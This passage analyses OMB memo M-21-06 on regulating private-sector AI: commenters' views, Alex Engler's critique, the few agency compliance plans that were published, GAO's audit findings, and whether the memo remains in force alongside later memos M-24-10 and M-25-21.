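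Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) and researchers at the university's Berkman Klein Center used economic and social context to argue that regulation and innovation "are not mutually exclusive". Their comment also evaluated the draft's reliance on cost-benefit analysis. OMB came closer to their first point in November, when it accepted that narrow rules could help companies compete and that safety rules could build public trust in an industry.

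Cost-benefit analysis can favour a new technology if the benefits are easier to count than the harms. An employer knows what a hiring tool saves, but nobody may be counting the people it wrongly rejects. The analysis can also be biased against a new technology, since a product that never reaches the market has no satisfied customers to count. Google suggested reducing both problems by running pilot programmes before regulating, so that agencies would not have to depend on speculative forecasts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted agencies to describe effects in words in every analysis, because numbers often need context. OMB kept its narrower advice to do so when an agency cannot quantify an effect.

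### Engler's critique

Alex Engler assessed the final memo in more detail in *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, published by Brookings in December 2020. He thought OMB was right to treat private AI separately from the government's own, to regulate by sector and application, and to reserve stronger protections for riskier systems. But he found the memo too focused on arguing that regulation should not hamper innovation, without a comparably broad account of AI's harms.

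The guidance does not quite support Engler's argument that OMB framed the principles as a checklist for agencies to work through before making any new AI rule. He based this on the instruction, just before the list, to consider regulation only after deciding that it is necessary. But agencies should make that decision "in light of the foregoing section", which is about innovation and comes before the principles. The principles also apply to non-regulatory approaches, so an agency cannot avoid them by choosing voluntary guidance.

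This correction does not help OMB much. An agency that follows the memo's sequence considers the effect on innovation first and may reach fairness and safety only after it has decided whether to regulate. However, the instruction includes the phrase "other considerations", so an agency could bring in fairness and safety earlier.

Engler also disputed OMB's statement that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues". He agreed that the government can ignore many of them, but argued that others can make discrimination systematic, shift power away from consumers and workers, and enable surveillance by companies. By contrast, CCIA (2020), a trade group for computer and communications companies, had wanted regulators to ask first whether a technology raises issues that existing rules cannot handle. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Engler's complaint is partly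 about enforcement. A law against discrimination in hiring covers algorithms too, but investigators need new skills to show that an algorithm discriminates.

Self-driving cars illustrate this disagreement. American Action Forum cited them as a success for soft law, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce held up the Transportation Department's successive editions of voluntary guidance as a model for other agencies. Engler thought the department needed new safety rules for these cars. Business Roundtable praised the draft but acknowledged that the self-driving car market might need a clear set of rules.

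Engler's example of an agency ignoring AI's risks was a housing regulation. He wrote that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that algorithms had discriminated against them. According to EPIC, the regulation gave landlords and lenders a defence if they had used a predictive tool that accurately assessed risk. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the regulation in October 2020, before OMB issued the final memo, so the example is evidence of the department's attitude but not of any effect of OMB's guidance.

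Finally, Engler doubted that OIRA's small staff had the expertise to review AI rules, and feared that its review could add to agencies' burdens. The best reply is that some agencies that can comment under principle 10 employ specialists. Google had asked for support to give agencies their own technical experts and adequate resources, but the final memo provides no money or staff.

### Supporters, and what changed

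Supporters thought the guidance was right to lean against regulation because delaying AI also harms people. The American Bankers Association, for example, backed the principles and argued that AI can help banks lend to more people. If a rule delays a good lending model by two years, people who would have qualified under that model go without loans, and few of them will know that the rule was the reason.

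American Action Forum argued that the United States leads in many technologies because, unlike Europe, it has avoided unnecessary precaution. The comparison is weak evidence at best, since America also has more venture capital and a large market with one main language. The think tank did accept that regulators may need to prevent harms that are "highly probable, real, irreversible, catastrophic". Critics could reasonably object to requiring that a harm be highly probable, because the case for precaution is strongest when a disaster is irreversible but nobody knows how probable it is.

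The final memo matches some requests from commenters and not others:

| Proposal | Who made it | Final memo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the guidance to independent agencies | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Included by name |
| Use narrowly tailored rules for specific harms | American Action Forum | Similar wording added |
| Consider frameworks for managing AI risk | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Added as a voluntary approach |
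| Work with other countries on compatible rules | Business Roundtable | Strengthened |
| Publish agency plans after public comment | Google | Publication required, but not comment |
| Cover government use of AI | EPIC | Not adopted |
| Prohibit secret profiling and unitary scoring | EPIC | Not adopted |
| Require human rights impact assessments | Amnesty International | Not adopted |
| Provide an explicit right to a remedy | Amnesty International | Not adopted |

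Business groups did better than rights groups, but this is weak evidence that they had more influence. OMB did not explain in the memo why it made any of these changes. Business groups mostly asked for adjustments to a text they already liked, while EPIC and Amnesty wanted new duties and prohibitions, some of which OMB had no power to create.

OMB also rejected a business objection on competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce expressed "strong concern" about the draft's warning that companies could use AI in ways that favour incumbents over new entrants. It wanted agencies to leave competition to the Justice Department and the FTC. OMB kept the warning, and its new instruction not to entrench incumbents applies to every agency that relies on industry's standards.

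## What did agencies do with the guidance, and where does it stand now?

Most agencies that probably had to give OMB a public plan for following M-21-06 had not published one by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. Researchers found five plans, and only one listed any power to regulate AI. The memo is probably still in force, but no official document confirms this.

### What a plan had to contain

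The plans are the easiest part of the guidance to check. OMB also suggested that agencies open more government data to AI developers, tell the public about AI's risks and benefits, help write technical standards and cooperate with other countries, but it did not ask for reports on any of this. For the plans, it set a deadline of 17 May 2021 and supplied a template, Appendix B, with five headings:

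1. statutes that direct or authorise the agency to regulate AI specifically;
2. information the agency already collects about private-sector AI, and any limits on using or sharing it;
3. priority AI applications that fall within the agency's regulatory powers;
4. existing processes, policies or regulations that inhibit the development or sale of AI;
5. regulatory actions on AI that the agency has planned or is considering, and how it has considered the memo's principles.

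Agencies had to draw on talks with interested parties when they listed priority applications and barriers. They had to send their plans to OIRA and post them on their websites.

Like the rest of the guidance, the template focuses more on barriers to AI than on its harms. It has a heading for rules that hinder AI, but none for harms that existing rules fail to prevent. It mentions the ten principles only under planned actions, so an agency that isn't preparing an AI rule could complete the template without mentioning fairness or safety.

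### Five plans from 41 agencies

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for the plans in October and November 2022. Executive Order 13859 required plans from "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and left a White House committee on AI to identify them. The researchers could find no public list, and a committee member they asked did not answer, so they estimated that 41 agencies had to write plans: the Cabinet-level departments and agencies with regulatory powers, 19 independent regulatory agencies, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which handled foreign aid.

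They searched for each plan in four ways, meant to imitate what a member of the public might try. They visited the web address that OMB had specified, searched Google, used the agency's own search engine, and looked through the library on AI.gov, the government's AI website. They found plans from five agencies, or 12%:

| Agency | Statutes | Information collections | Priority uses | Barriers | Planned actions |
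| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health and Human Services | 11 | 32 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| USAID | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development had not published plans, and neither had any of the 19 independent agencies. Some of them, including Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had published AI strategies, but these contained too little about regulation to count as plans.

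The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, had the most complete plan. Seven of its 12 priority uses were private-sector products that it regulates, such as an algorithm for wrist fractures. The others were mostly opportunities to shape private AI, such as by improving datasets. The barriers it reported included data held separately by different organisations and worries about sharing data under health privacy law. It also planned to impose clinical holds, which stop a trial from going ahead, so at least one agency used the template to report a restriction on AI as well as barriers to it.

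Lawrence and colleagues attributed this detail to work the department was already doing, including an AI strategy, the FDA's action plan for AI medical devices and a "Trustworthy AI Playbook". According to GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website*, the department also meant the playbook to meet requirements in M-21-06. But the playbook was mostly a guide to the department's own AI investments, which the memo does not cover.

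The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. Its *M-21-06* (2021) web page on the memo says only that the department "has no information in response". The page is dated 15 August 2021, three months after the deadline.

"None" may be a fair answer under the first heading, because OMB asked for statutes that specifically concern AI and Congress had passed few of those. Health and Human Services read the question more broadly and listed two statutes that do not mention AI but might give the department indirect authority. "None" is harder to defend under the third heading. The Department of Energy, for example, sets efficiency standards for household appliances, some of which now have AI features.

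The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 14 priority uses, such as identifying patients at risk of suicide, but no power to regulate AI. All three barriers to AI that it listed were privacy laws. The template made such answers likely because agencies were asked what inhibits AI, but not what the inhibiting rules protect.

### Why so few?

The figure of 41 is probably too high. It includes OMB, which wrote the memo, and OSTP, which does not regulate companies. A better list appeared a year later in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the report, OSTP said it had designated 14 of the 23 civilian agencies in the audit as implementing agencies, but it had never told them. OSTP officials thought the agencies should have known because each had a member on the White House committee. Some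 of the agencies told GAO they had not known.

The Stanford researchers had checked 12 of those 14 agencies, all but NASA and the National Science Foundation. Three of the 12 (Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs) had published plans, a rate of 25%, which is better than 12% but still poor. The Environmental Protection Agency and USAID published plans even though OSTP had not designated them. The researchers singled out the Department of Housing and Urban Development for its missing plan, but it may never have been required to publish one.

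Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed too little technical expertise, too few staff and weak leadership. They cited an estimate that less than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60% into industry. They also blamed vague instructions. GAO's audit strongly supports this explanation, since agencies are unlikely to write a plan they do not know is required.

The evidence that agencies lacked the capacity to comply is weaker. The researchers inferred a shortage of staff and expertise mainly from what agencies had failed to do, without measuring either at each agency. Filling in the template also mostly requires lawyers who know the agency's statutes and rules, not machine-learning experts, and the Department of Transportation, for example, has plenty of lawyers.

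Politics may explain at least as much. The memo came from an administration that had lost the election, and the plans were due almost four months after President Joe Biden took office. The researchers acknowledged that officials may put less effort into a policy they do not expect to last, or one far from their agency's main work. They also noted that agencies may neglect duties that nobody enforces, and the memo has no penalty for a missing plan.

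The search may have missed some plans, since an agency could have emailed its plan to OIRA without posting it, or posted it somewhere the researchers did not look. But OMB required agencies to post the plans so that the public could read them, and a plan that four searches cannot find does not serve that purpose. The researchers first released the count in December 2022, in Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), and an agency may have published a plan since. Several agencies posted inventories of their own AI uses, or explained that they had none, but a different order required this.

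In December 2023, GAO still treated the plans as a requirement and wanted OSTP to draw up and share a list of the agencies that should respond to M-21-06. *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI* (2024), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, went further. It urged Biden to have agencies finish the inventory of legal powers that the memo had requested, and then set out strategies for using those powers. Although Vought's memo warned against overregulation, the inventory is just as useful to someone who wants more regulation.

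### Is the memo still in force?

Biden's OMB does not appear to have rescinded M-21-06. OMB's list of its memos, *Memoranda*, has notes beside many that later memos rescinded. There are notes beside M-21-01, M-21-02 and M-21-03, but none beside M-21-06. Within six weeks of Biden's inauguration, his officials had revoked other Trump memos, including one on diversity training and another on funding for cities that Trump had accused of permitting anarchy.

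The missing note is good evidence but not proof, because the list contains at least one mistake, a misplaced note that marks M-25-04 as rescinding itself. M-21-06 also has no expiry date, although some OMB memos do, according to the federal guide *OMB Memoranda*.

Trump's second administration does not seem to have withdrawn the memo either. OMB issued dozens of memos between January 2025 and 24 June 2026, and none of their titles mentions rescinding or replacing M-21-06. This is not conclusive, because OMB has rescinded at least one AI memo without saying so in the new memo's title. No official document says that M-21-06 still applies, but the most likely reading is that it does.

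On his first day in office, Biden revoked Executive Orders 13771 and 13777, which Vought had cited in the memo when he told agencies to look for "deregulatory actions". The first had required agencies to identify two existing rules for repeal for each new one, and the second had set up task forces to find rules to cut. Revoking them had little effect on the rest of the memo. In January 2025, Trump issued a stricter version of the first order, which requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one.

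Biden also revoked the order that had required agencies to maintain public web pages for their guidance documents. OMB had told agencies to post their AI plans on those pages by a May deadline, but agencies no longer had to keep the pages up. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew its procedures for guidance documents because of the revocation, according to Justia's *Executive Office of the President 2021*.

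The most important order was Executive Order 13859, which required both the memo and the agency plans. Biden left it in place, and GAO was still auditing agencies' compliance with it near the end of his third year in office.

### The memos on the government's own AI

Two later OMB memos, M-24-10 and M-25-21, cover agencies' own use of AI and did not replace the 2020 guidance. In March 2024, Biden's OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as M-24-10, partly under his Executive Order 14110 on AI. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and OMB then issued two new memos on using and buying AI, as GAO (2025) reported. One of them, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10.

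M-24-10 and M-25-21 cover AI that agencies use themselves, which Vought left out of M-21-06. For example, M-25-21 applies when a Veterans Affairs hospital uses AI to read its patients' scans. Agencies also write compliance plans under M-25-21. The Health and Human Services compliance plan is separate from the department's plan on regulating AI.

### Later uses of the memo

The distinction caused trouble for a coalition that tried to use M-21-06 to save M-24-10. On 6 March 2025, 13 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EPIC and Access Now, wrote to Vought, who was again OMB director. Their letter, ACLU's *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), asked him to keep public inventories of the government's AI uses and minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Those practices included testing in realistic conditions,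 independent review, and stopping use of any AI system whose risks could not be reduced to an acceptable level.

The groups argued that Trump's first administration had laid the foundations for these safeguards. They quoted Vought's memo to him, including its principles on discrimination and transparency and its advice to work out which risks are acceptable. Vought would have struggled to dismiss those principles as Biden's, since they came from his own memo.

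However, the argument is weak as a reading of M-21-06. The letter described the memo as urging agencies to inform the public about their own uses of AI, but the memo expressly does not cover those uses, an omission EPIC had objected to in 2020. The groups had better support in Trump's December 2020 order, which did concern government use, and in Congress's later requirement that agencies keep inventories of their AI.

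OMB replaced M-24-10 four weeks later. The new memo kept the inventories and a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The letter may have helped, but OMB could not have dropped the inventories because the law required them.

Other federal actions resemble parts of M-21-06, but there is no clear sign that it influenced them. Kratsios, who had promoted the draft in 2020, became director of OSTP in March 2025. That September, OSTP asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder the development or use of AI. This request is close to the fourth heading of the agency plans, except that OSTP asked companies and the public directly instead of relying on agencies to do so. That was probably a sensible change after the poor response to the plans, but saying the plans were the reason would be a guess.

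In December 2025, Trump issued an order against state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, as the law firm Epstein Becker & Green described it. Vought's earlier advice on state laws, in M-21-06, was more cautious.

The FDA asked for feedback on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and scholars at Stanford HAI responded in October 2026. OMB recommended in Appendix A that agencies ask for feedback before proposing a rule, though the FDA often did this before the memo existed.
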